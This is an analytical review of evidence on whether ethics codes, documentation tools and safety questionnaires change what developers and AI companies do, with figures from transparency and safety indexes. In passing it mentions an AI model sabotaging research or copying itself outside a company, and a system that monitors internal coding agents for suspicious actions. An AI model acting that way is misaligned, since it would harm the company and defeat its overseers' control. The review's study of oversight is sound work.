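The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics that it intends as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read a short version of the code and were told it was central to the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Both groups then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas that developers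 had posted online.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses in any of the 11 situations. One situation was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut the pollution from diesel cars only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 38% of those who had not. In another situation, 10% of those who had seen the code would have taken company data home on a personal hard drive, compared with 11% of those who had not.

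The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points in a single situation, while the psychology trials suggest an effect closer to three points. Each situation also spelled out the dilemma and offered two options, so participants didn't have to spot the problem themselves. A questionnaire might have more effect if it raises a problem that a developer has overlooked. Still, the results don't support the idea that general principles change a developer's choice once the problem is obvious.

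A concrete example may work better. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterward, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). But students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

### Filling in the blanks

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model, including its purpose, performance and possible ethical problems. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, calls each model's description a "model card" and teaches people how to write one, but it doesn't check the content before publication.

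*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) examines 132 descriptions of models from several sources. Of the 50 model cards from Hugging Face, only one discussed ethics or bias. On average, these cards covered about as much as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen to write model cards covered more, but they may already have cared more about documentation. Across all 132 descriptions, 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% explained what the developers had done about it. One company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

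The researchers thought developers needed prompting while they worked, so they built a tool that shows the standard headings beside the developer's code. It explains what belongs under each heading, links to good examples and points out empty sections before the developer exports the document. An empty heading such as "Ethical considerations" prompts the developer much as a self-assessment question would.

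The researchers tested the tool with 16 people who had built and shared models. Everyone learned about model cards, then spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, developing another and improving an incomplete card. Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two of the three wrote that the model used data on race and ethnicity.

A difference of three to none would arise by chance about one time in five. The tool's effect could also be larger in practice, because the researchers had just reminded both groups about model cards. They acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study such prompts.

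The researchers had planted three errors in each participant's card. Participants with the tool corrected nine of their 24 errors, and those without it corrected ten. The prompts may have changed which topics developers wrote about, much as the checklists changed what scientists disclosed, but they did not make the documents more accurate.

### Telling developers to protect passwords

The best evidence that developers change their practices comes from experiments on password storage. If a website stores passwords in readable *plaintext*, anyone who steals the database can log in as any user. Developers should instead *hash* each password, which turns it into a string that is impractical to reverse. They should also add random data, called a *salt*, so that two people with the same password don't get the same string. Researchers score the developers' code from 0 to 7, and a 6 meets the industry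 standard.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) asked 20 computer science students to write code for registering new users. Half were told to store the passwords securely, and none of the others did so. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) found that 14 of the 20 students given this instruction at least attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 who weren't. That difference converts to a standardized effect size of about 1.7, compared with an average of 0.06 for asking people about their health behavior.

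Some students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by hiring freelance developers. The freelancers also rarely stored passwords securely unless the client asked.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the experiment with developers who could use AI assistants. Between February and June 2024, they hired 80 freelancers and randomly assigned 20 to each of four sets of instructions. Anyone who submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext then got a message asking for a secure version.

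| Instruction at the start | First submissions in plaintext | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Of the 40 freelancers without the security instruction, 32 submitted plaintext, compared with nine of the 40 who had it. Telling people to use AI did not have the same effect. In a companion experiment with 21 students in 2023, ChatGPT gave one student several suggestions, including a secure hashing method. The student adopted all of them except that one.

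The message at the end worked about as well as the instruction at the start. Of the 41 freelancers who received it, 35 sent in a new version. This suggests that a prompt can still change the work after a developer has finished a first version, provided somebody has found a specific fault in the code and asked for a correction.

Two other results cast doubt on developers' self-assessments. Of the 40 freelancers who got the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Of the 40 who didn't get it, only six submitted working code that didn't leave the passwords in plaintext. Because the instruction was randomly assigned, the two groups should have been about equally conscientious, so most of those 31 were probably wrong about what they would have done.

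The six people who refused to revise their code had all used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Most of them thought that Base64 or the database already protected the passwords. If a form had asked them whether their system stored passwords securely, they would probably have answered yes in good faith.

These figures are already old. The freelancers mostly used early-2024 chatbots to answer questions and write pieces of code. Today's agents can write a whole login system and may well hash the passwords without being told, so four in five developers would not necessarily still submit plaintext. The broader finding that developers tend to deliver what the client asks for may hold for longer, especially for safety measures that aren't yet standard practice.

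### From an instruction to a question

The instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely" is a requirement from a paying client, while a self-assessment question such as "How does your system store passwords?" only raises the subject. The effects of such instructions are therefore a poor guide to the effects of questions, except that developers may treat a question as a requirement if they think a customer or regulator expects a particular answer.

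Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, came closer to testing whether asking developers a question changes what they do. They recruited 138 developers online and asked them to write code, or a rough outline of it, for storing a password. Before starting, 61 had to describe how the password should be stored and note any special requirements. The request didn't mention security, and they could answer in any form. The other 77 began the task without this step.

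The developers who had to write a plan scored an average of 1.03 out of 7, compared with 0.47 for the others (p = 0.024). In the planning group, 44% did at least one thing right, compared with 34% of the rest. The averages differ by about half a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research, but nearly a third of the gap comes from two developers, the only people in the experiment who met the industry standard.

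This experiment is the most relevant to whether thinking through a safety question improves the work, because it used random assignment and measured the code itself. It also suggests that a question can remind developers of what they already know but can't supply knowledge they lack. Most of the developers who wrote a plan still earned no points for protecting the stored password. Many were confident in their approach and had considered sensible threats, but their knowledge of how to store a password was out of date.

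Some of the other developers said afterward that they had made a plan without being asked. They scored 0.53 on average, only slightly better than the 0.38 of those who said they hadn't. Hallett and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison that leaves these voluntary planners out of the control group. Leaving them out makes the two groups less alike than random assignment made them, so 1.03 and 0.47 are the better figures to use. The p-value of 0.024 also comes from one of six comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all six.

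When Yardim and colleagues piloted their student experiment with one volunteer, the volunteer opened the final survey too early and read its security questions. The researchers judged that this had primed the volunteer to think about security, so they told later participants to leave the survey until the end. They had also kept questions about security expertise out of the opening survey to avoid priming participants. Researchers who study developers evidently take the question-behavior effect seriously enough to guard against it, but this anecdote and these precautions don't show how large the effect is.

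### Aware of the problem already

A questionnaire that only raises awareness adds little if AI developers already know their systems' risks. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed 86 more. Most were well aware of problems such as leaked data and biased output. Their safety practices were often inadequate, particularly when they were preparing a project and choosing a model, and varied a lot between developers. The main difficulty they described was a lack of concrete guidance and policies.

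*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, from seven interviews and 51 survey responses, that organizations had ethical guidelines but developers rarely had a practical way to apply them in daily work.

Both studies rely on developers' self-reports, and their participants may be unusually interested in the subject. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13. But if volunteers like these know about the risks and still do too little, lack of awareness is probably not their main obstacle. Their complaint also fits the password experiments, in which a specific request worked much better than a general chance to think.

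There is less evidence about full-length AI assessments in use. Lee and colleagues tried their question bank on eight AI projects in 2023. They asked members of each team three to five questions from it for each ethical principle, in interviews of up to 90 minutes. They then used the answers to identify risks and the teams' feedback to improve the questions. A later case study drew on 28 companies. These exercises helped the researchers build a better questionnaire, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether answering it changed any of the projects.

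The researchers also warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking, and they recommend asking for evidence with each answer. For example, anyone who looked at the code of the freelancers who trusted Base64 could have seen the mistake.

### When a language model drafts the answers

A developer who has to complete a long safety form can now ask a language model to write it. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets for Machine Learning* (2024) describes using these models to fill in information about datasets, including how people gathered the data and "social concerns" such as bias, privacy and whether the data represents the right population. These are among the questions dataset creators are meant to think about when they complete a datasheet.

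Whether it matters that a model fills in the questionnaire depends on how the questionnaire is supposed to help. In Boyd's experiment, the engineers read a datasheet that Boyd had filled in. Any benefit to them came from reading the answers rather than writing them, so an accurate datasheet drafted by a model might have worked just as well. Automation could even increase this benefit, because many datasets and models would otherwise have no useful documentation.

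But if the benefit comes from the effort of answering, as it apparently did for the developers who had to write a plan, having a model draft the answers could remove that benefit. The team would have a better-looking form but might never have discussed the problem. None of these experiments compared developers who wrote their own answers with developers who approved a draft, so the size of any loss is unknown.

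Reviewing the draft could preserve some of the benefit if people did it carefully, but they may not. Eleven of the 21 students in Yardim and colleagues' laboratory said it was important to check what an AI assistant produces, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. Those students had to make their programs run, which exposes some mistakes. A safety form has no such test, so a developer can submit a fluent but wrong answer about human oversight without finding out whether anyone can stop the system.

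## What did AI companies do after answering safety and transparency questionnaires?

AI companies published much more about their models when researchers gave them a form to fill in, but most of the companies that researchers scored again a year later got lower scores. There is far less evidence that answering changed how companies build, test or release models. Some practices changed between rounds of questions, but the companies usually had other reasons to change them.

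The evidence comes from three voluntary questionnaires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by Stanford University researchers, covers what companies disclose. The AI Safety Index survey, run by a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute, covers their safety practices. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework covers some of both.

### A form worth 14 points

The transparency index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. A developer gets one point for each item it makes public from a list of 100. In the first two editions, 32 items covered what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), 33 covered the model and its risks, and 35 covered how people access and use it.

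For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for information that ten developers had already published. The average score was 37. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they asked 19 developers to each write a report covering every indicator, and 14 agreed. The researchers scored the reports and spent several weeks discussing the scores with the companies, which could add information to earn more points. The average rose to 58.

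In the second edition, the form both prompted companies to disclose information and supplied the data used to score them. A company that had never published its energy use could gain a point by writing the figure on the form, which the researchers then published. On average, developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, some of it too vague to earn a point, and this added 14.2 points to their scores. Without those points, the average score would have been 57.9 − 14.2 = 43.7, only about seven points above the 2023 figure.

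About two-thirds of the 21-point rise came directly from the reporting process. The rest could have come from information the 2023 search missed, information companies published on their own between the two editions, or differences in which companies took part.

This change in disclosure is the clearest effect of answering questions in any of the three records. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, illustrates it best because the researchers scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Its score rose from 25 to 75. The company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and disclosed that building the model had emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Answering could not reduce those emissions because they had already occurred, just as the *PLOS ONE* checklist could not randomize mice in a finished experiment.

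Companies made other gains with even less effort. Their scores for describing their data labor rose from 17% to 50% of available points, largely because several clarified that they didn't use outside workers. Scores for policies on how a model should behave rose from 23% to 69%. To earn those points, a company mostly had to state whether it had such a policy and how it enforced it.

Companies did worse on the points that required more work. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had evaluated their models for unintentional harms such as bias, and four for deliberate misuse. If completing the form had changed practice, some companies would probably have run the evaluations they were missing. But they had only about four months between the first request and the final scores, which isn't long to design and run a new evaluation and get approval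 to publish the results.

Even disclosure was hard for large companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing some information. In other cases, the company didn't have the information, or feared lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets. Changing how a company tests a model probably involves even more people than disclosing information does.

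*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies developed internal transparency processes for the 2024 edition. This is one sign that the form changed companies' internal practices, though the change concerns how they produce disclosures, not how they make models safe.

### Returning companies and newcomers

Eight of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition had also appeared in 2023. If a public score makes a company more open, these eight should have scored higher than the six newcomers. On average, they scored only about one point above the newcomers' 57.5.

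The six companies scored for the first time in 2024 averaged about 20 points more than the ten companies that researchers first scored in 2023. The obvious difference is that the 2024 newcomers wrote their own reports. This suggests that the higher scores came mostly from filling in the form, and that having a previous score added little.

Several factors complicate this comparison. The newcomers could read the 2023 edition to see what would earn points. Three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, as had three of the eight returning developers. Developers that release weights tend to score higher, so the one-point gap may slightly understate the benefit of having been scored before. Two of the original ten companies, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part in 2024, and Inflection had been one of the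 lowest scorers.

The returning companies' scores on the same form also rose by very different amounts. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Hugging Face and its partners 32, and Amazon 29. The researchers count Hugging Face as returning, although it had different partners and a different model the second time. OpenAI gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

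### Lower scores in 2025

The average score fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition, but much of this fall may not reflect a drop in transparency. Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators and made them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also scored a different set of companies, which included xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time.

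Fewer companies filled in the form, too. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the research team wrote the other six. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. This is consistent with the idea that answering leads companies to disclose more, but companies that care about transparency are also more likely to write a report.

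Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell. All six had written their own reports in 2024.

| Company | Wrote its own report in 2025? | Change in score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | −2 |
| Anthropic | No | −5 |
| Google | Yes | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | −29 |
| Mistral | No | −37 |

Answering a second time didn't guarantee that a company stayed as open as before. Meta filled in the form again and lost half its score. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped writing their reports, but Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its score while Anthropic lost only five points.

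In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to build its flagship model, and how much carbon this emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. The 2025 report covered a newer model, Jamba-1.6, so the company had failed to provide new figures rather than retracted the old ones. This kind of disclosure takes new work for every model.

Despite stricter indicators, IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, up from near the average in 2024. It also disclosed six things that no other company did. The top three companies in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses. In 2024, some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Customer demand may have influenced these companies more than the questionnaire did.

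### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on large AI companies about twice a year, and a panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F. To fill gaps in the public record, the institute also sends the companies a survey, which now has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of new models, and nine on other safety practices and teams.

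Most questions are multiple choice, and companies can skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers but can't verify them. It also counts answering the survey as one of its indicators, so a company gets some credit for responding, whatever its answers are.

In Summer 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer now called Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering. The table gives each company's grade and score (an A is 4.0) from the Summer 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the next two editions.

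| Company | Rounds answered | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Last two | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | All three | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Last two | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Last one | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | All three | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
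| xAI | First two | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | None | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | None | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Meta's score rose by 0.22 when it began answering the survey, and xAI's fell by 0.52 when it stopped, but these changes may have had other causes. The two largest changes in the table were at DeepSeek, whose score rose by 0.65 in one round and fell by 0.55 in the next. The survey can't have caused either change, because DeepSeek has never answered it.

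The averages don't show a consistent effect of answering either, because the companies that answered did worse than the others over one interval and better over the next. Between Summer and Winter 2025, the five companies that answered the winter survey gained 0.20 on average, while the two that didn't, Meta and DeepSeek, gained 0.35. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the five companies that answered lost 0.03 on average, while the three that did not answer lost 0.39.

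The grades are a poor measure of changes in practice because the institute increased the number of indicators from 33 to 35 and then to 37, and the panel's membership changed. One of the two indicators added in 2026 covers major safety incidents, and reviewers marked xAI down for reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. Those reports probably contributed more to xAI's F than its failure to answer the survey.

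### The same questions, asked again

The answers to individual questions are more useful than the grades. Only OpenAI and Z.ai have answered all three times, but several other companies' answers can be compared over the seven months between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Question | Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
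| Is your whistleblowing policy public? | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Did independent organizations test your model before release? | Z.ai | Yes | No |
| Did outside tests finish before broad use inside the company? | OpenAI | No | No |
| Must you notify authorities if a model's risk is unacceptable? | OpenAI | No | No |
| Do you have a plan to keep human-level AI under control? | Z.ai | Working on it | Yes, internally |
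| How many technical staff work mainly on safety? | Z.ai | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

Anthropic's new whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change in practice. In July 2025, the institute recommended that Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic answered the survey for the first time that winter, saying that the policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon. By the following summer, it had published a policy on reporting violations of its main safety framework. Compared with the old policy, the new one also gave employees more ways to report a violation and let them ask informally about a possible one.

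The institute had also advised Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish a whistleblowing policy. A year later, its reviewers counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published one, which meant that one of the four companies given the recommendation had followed it.

OpenAI's answers mostly stayed the same. In all three rounds, held over about a year, it reported that outside testers had finished their work only after many teams inside the company were already using the model. This is one of the more important questions in the survey because a model can do damage inside a company too, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

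However, OpenAI did adopt a related safeguard. In the answers the Future of Life Institute published in Summer 2025, OpenAI wrote that its framework required extra safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capabilities, and that it had no such models. Its winter answer was almost identical. By Summer 2026, OpenAI was running a system that reviews what its internal coding agents do and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The survey's list of possible safeguards had included a very similar system from the start.

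OpenAI said its models were becoming so good at hacking that even using them inside the company was risky. That concern is enough to explain what OpenAI did, even without the nonprofit's survey.

Z.ai's answers show that a changed answer can mean little. The company first said it was working on a plan for controlling human-level AI, then said it had one, but it hasn't published the plan, and reviewers gave it an F for this part of the index in both rounds. Its safety staff also appeared to shrink, but it may only have counted them differently. In the winter it counted an evaluation team, a safety team and a team that does the later stages of training, and in the summer it counted only a "Safety Center".

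Z.ai's loss of outside testing looks more serious. In the winter, Z.ai named a Chinese government-affiliated research academy as its tester and said that testers could publish their findings without the company's approval. The institute publicly praised this as a step toward outside oversight. Despite this, Z.ai said half a year later that it hadn't commissioned any independent testing before release.

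### Copied answers and ticked boxes

Some companies reused their old answers. OpenAI's reply about retaliation against whistleblowers was identical in the last two rounds, including a complaint about how the question was worded. OpenAI also reused a passage saying it had successfully withdrawn a faulty model update, changing "within the last year" in the winter to "last year" in the summer.

In Summer 2026, the institute also let companies skip the whole whistleblowing section if they said nothing had changed since the previous year. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped it, although Z.ai had no earlier answers to carry over because it had declined to answer those questions in the winter. Skipping the section saves companies time, but it also means they don't have to think about the questions again.

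Other answers contradict themselves. One question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind picked the option for companies that had modified the model afterward and described every change in its documentation, but then said that the model card's summary didn't mention the very minor changes it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argued that a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, met the standard. In the winter round, one respondent said it had tested its model in at least three high-risk areas, but ticked only one when asked which.

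Google DeepMind also told the institute in the winter that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and linked to Google's general code of conduct, which the reviewers did not count as a published policy. The company may well have thought its answer was correct. As with the freelancers who believed Base64 protected their passwords, the problem only shows up when somebody else checks the evidence for the answer.

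### Four companies weaken their pledges to pause

The most important change between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 was that companies weakened their safety promises. Several had said in their safety frameworks that they would pause development or release if a model became too dangerous and they lacked adequate safeguards. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the main news about the index.

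Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor doesn't follow similar ones. The reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

All four of these companies answered the Summer 2026 survey. The fifth respondent, Z.ai, has not published a safety framework, so it had no such pledge to weaken.

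The new conditions about competitors suggest that the companies weakened their pledges because none of them wants to stop while the others carry on. There is no good reason to think this was moral licensing, in which the companies would have felt free to weaken their pledges because they had just shown how responsible they were. The companies that answer safety surveys are also the ones that make detailed safety pledges, so only they have much to retract. Meta had also never answered the survey before this round.

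The survey has no question about whether a company would pause, so even someone who believes in the question-behavior effect wouldn't expect answering the survey to protect these pledges. It does have a question about how far the company has put its safety framework into practice, and Google DeepMind chose the highest option, "fully implemented". A company can truthfully give that answer after removing the hardest commitment from its framework. Researchers who study decoupling usually look for a gap between policy and practice, but a company can also close that gap by weakening the policy.

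### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima framework has 39 questions about how organizations that develop advanced AI identify and manage its risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization made up mostly of wealthy countries, publishes the answers. Some participants have told the OECD that preparing their answers had benefits inside their organizations.

This is plausible, because to answer 39 questions, somebody has to find out what the legal, security and research teams are doing, and may discover that nobody is doing something important. But the evidence is what volunteers said about an exercise they had chosen to do. Their comments alone are evidence of reflection, and a company can find a discussion useful without changing anything afterward.

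The published reports can't show whether companies changed their behavior. Analysts at the Brookings Institution found that the reports rarely distinguish what a company does from what it plans to do. For example, suppose a company writes two years running that it "works with outside experts to test advanced models". It may have started the testing between the two reports, which would be a big improvement, or it may have been describing a plan both times.

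At least one question in the AI Safety Index survey makes changes easier to track, because a company has to say whether its safety framework is unpublished, partly in place, substantially in place or fully in place. The answer may be wrong, but readers can see whether it changes. The Hiroshima framework has since moved to version 2.0, so anyone comparing a company's reports over time must also check that the questions are the same.

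The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for submitting a Hiroshima report and for answering its own survey. This credit can encourage companies to complete both, and their openness scores may rise even if neither changes what they do.

### Did the questions cause any of this?

Completing the 2024 transparency index was at least partly responsible for companies disclosing more. The new information appeared on the form itself or in documents that companies updated in response to it. Almost every other change in behavior has several competing explanations, and nobody can separate them without something like a randomized trial.

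Companies that answer safety questionnaires differ from companies that refuse. Anthropic led the AI Safety Index in Summer 2025, before it had answered any survey questions, so differences between its safety practices and those of DeepSeek or Mistral can't be credited to the survey. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because a company may start answering when it decides to take safety more seriously, and that decision would then cause both the answers and the improvements.

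New laws are another explanation. The institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI did so even though it had stopped answering the survey, while Z.ai had answered three times and still had no published framework. Being subject to these laws seems to predict publishing a fuller framework better than answering surveys does.

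Some of the answers also reflect the law. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This wording closely matches SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that protects whistleblowers. Anthropic also released its new reporting policy while companies were preparing for such laws, which weakens the case that the survey led to it.

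Publicity could also explain changes in what companies do. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it had asked departing employees to sign very restrictive agreements not to criticize the company. Google DeepMind first answered the survey in the same year that 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge, and its answer about outside testing linked to a news story about the accusation. An index also creates publicity, so even if a company improves because of one, the cause may be the bad grade and the headlines rather than answering the questions.

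Competition can give a company a reason to improve safety when business customers want to know about it, or to cut corners when a rival is about to release a better model. Pressure from rivals is at least part of the reason companies weakened their pause pledges. If a questionnaire had a small positive effect at the same time, it would be undetectable.

### An audit that did better

A study of face recognition is an example of stronger evidence. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

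The three companies from the first audit had reduced their gaps considerably, while the other two had gaps about as large as the first three had originally. The audit probably made a difference, because an industry-wide improvement should have reduced the other two companies' gaps as well.

The 2024 transparency index also compares returning companies with newcomers, but the gap there was only about one point. One reason may be that the 2024 newcomers had filled in the form too, whereas Amazon and Kairos had not been through anything comparable before Raji and Buolamwini tested them. The two exercises were also very different. The face recognition researchers tested products instead of questioning companies, and they published the results by name, so the companies had a specific fault to fix. A second test could then show whether they had fixed it, which questionnaire answers could not.

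In the audit, outsiders measured a change in the product. That doesn't prove public testing always works, because the audit compared three companies with two others and didn't assign them at random. A company may also find it easier to reduce errors on a known kind of test than to change how it makes decisions about risk.

In 2022, Kogen published a study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which ranked 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen read Ranking Digital Rights' internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and could be a useful resource for social movements.

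Interviews can reveal what scores can't, such as whether an employee used a low ranking to win an argument with a manager. But the people who agree to talk about an index are probably the ones who paid attention to it, and campaigners have reason to think their efforts worked. Still, Kogen's conclusion suggests a different route from the one psychologists study. An index can influence a company by giving employees, campaigners and customers something to use against the company, even if the person who filled in the form soon forgot about it.

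## How can a self-assessment be designed to change practice?

A self-assessment is most likely to change what a developer does if someone outside the team checks the answers and the release has to wait for them. Better wording probably helps too, but less. The wording change with the most evidence behind it is asking a team to plan a specific action.

Nobody has tested any of these features on a safety questionnaire for AI developers. Most of the effect sizes come from studies of voters, patients, doctors and office workers, who were usually making their own decisions about things they already approved of. The effects can't simply be added together, because a team that has made a good plan has less to gain from a reminder.

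### Predictions and plans

The simplest way to improve the question "Do you test your models for this danger?" is to ask instead whether the team will run the test before its next release. Of the question types that Wood and colleagues compared, those asking people to predict their own behavior had the largest average effect, but a much larger experiment found no effect.

*Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports an experiment involving 287,228 people during the 2008 American presidential election. A phone call encouraging people to vote had no significant effect on turnout, and neither did one that also asked whether they expected to vote. A third version added questions about what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. This version raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people the callers reached.

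The gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. In larger households, none of the calls made a difference, perhaps because people who live together had already discussed when to vote. A release team discusses its schedule regularly, so asking it for a plan may help less than asking someone who works alone.

A prediction is still worth having on the form, because somebody can check later whether it came true.

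### If-then plans

An *implementation intention* is a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". The plan ties the action to something people will notice, which is meant to remind them of their good intentions when they would otherwise forget to act on them.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) counts a plan only if it links a noticeable cue to an action the person can take immediately. Many plans don't meet this standard. Planning to go for a run on Thursday at 6pm doesn't qualify, because nothing in the plan will catch the person's attention at that time. By the same standard, "we will test for cyberattack skills in March" is a weaker plan than "when a model gets its release number, the release manager starts the cyberattack test."

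As with the question-behavior effect, the estimates have shrunk as the evidence has grown. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) found an average effect of 0.65 across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer updated it in 2024 with 642 tests, and the average fell to 0.36, according to The Behavioral Scientist, a website about behavioral research. Plans in the strict if-then format had a somewhat larger effect, 0.43, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that the tests of these plans include a heavy share of laboratory studies in which researchers gave people a ready-made plan.

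Publication bias probably inflates these figures as well. One earlier review of healthy eating found an average of 0.26, which fell to 0.12 after correction. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average was 0.31, or 0.18 without some small studies that had unusually large effects. (Leaving out the studies with a high risk of bias instead *raised* it to 0.52, so the children's results don't all point the same way.)

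If 40% of AI teams would run a test anyway, an effect of 0.12 would raise that to 45%, and an effect of 0.36 would raise it to 56%. It is safer to plan for the lower figure. Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own result is also modest. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, people who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people who got the same encouragement but made no such plan. All of these studies relied on what people said they ate.

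Plans may also work less well for things people have to do repeatedly. *The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 877 gym members. Some chose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and others only recorded when they had exercised before. The planners didn't go more often than the others, although most members thought planning was helpful.

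Software teams, unlike gym members, can automate some of their plans. If the plan is to run a test when a certain event occurs in the release system, an engineer can program the system to start the test, whether or not anyone remembers the plan. The best answer to a question that asks for a plan may therefore be a link to the code that starts the test.

### An owner and a date

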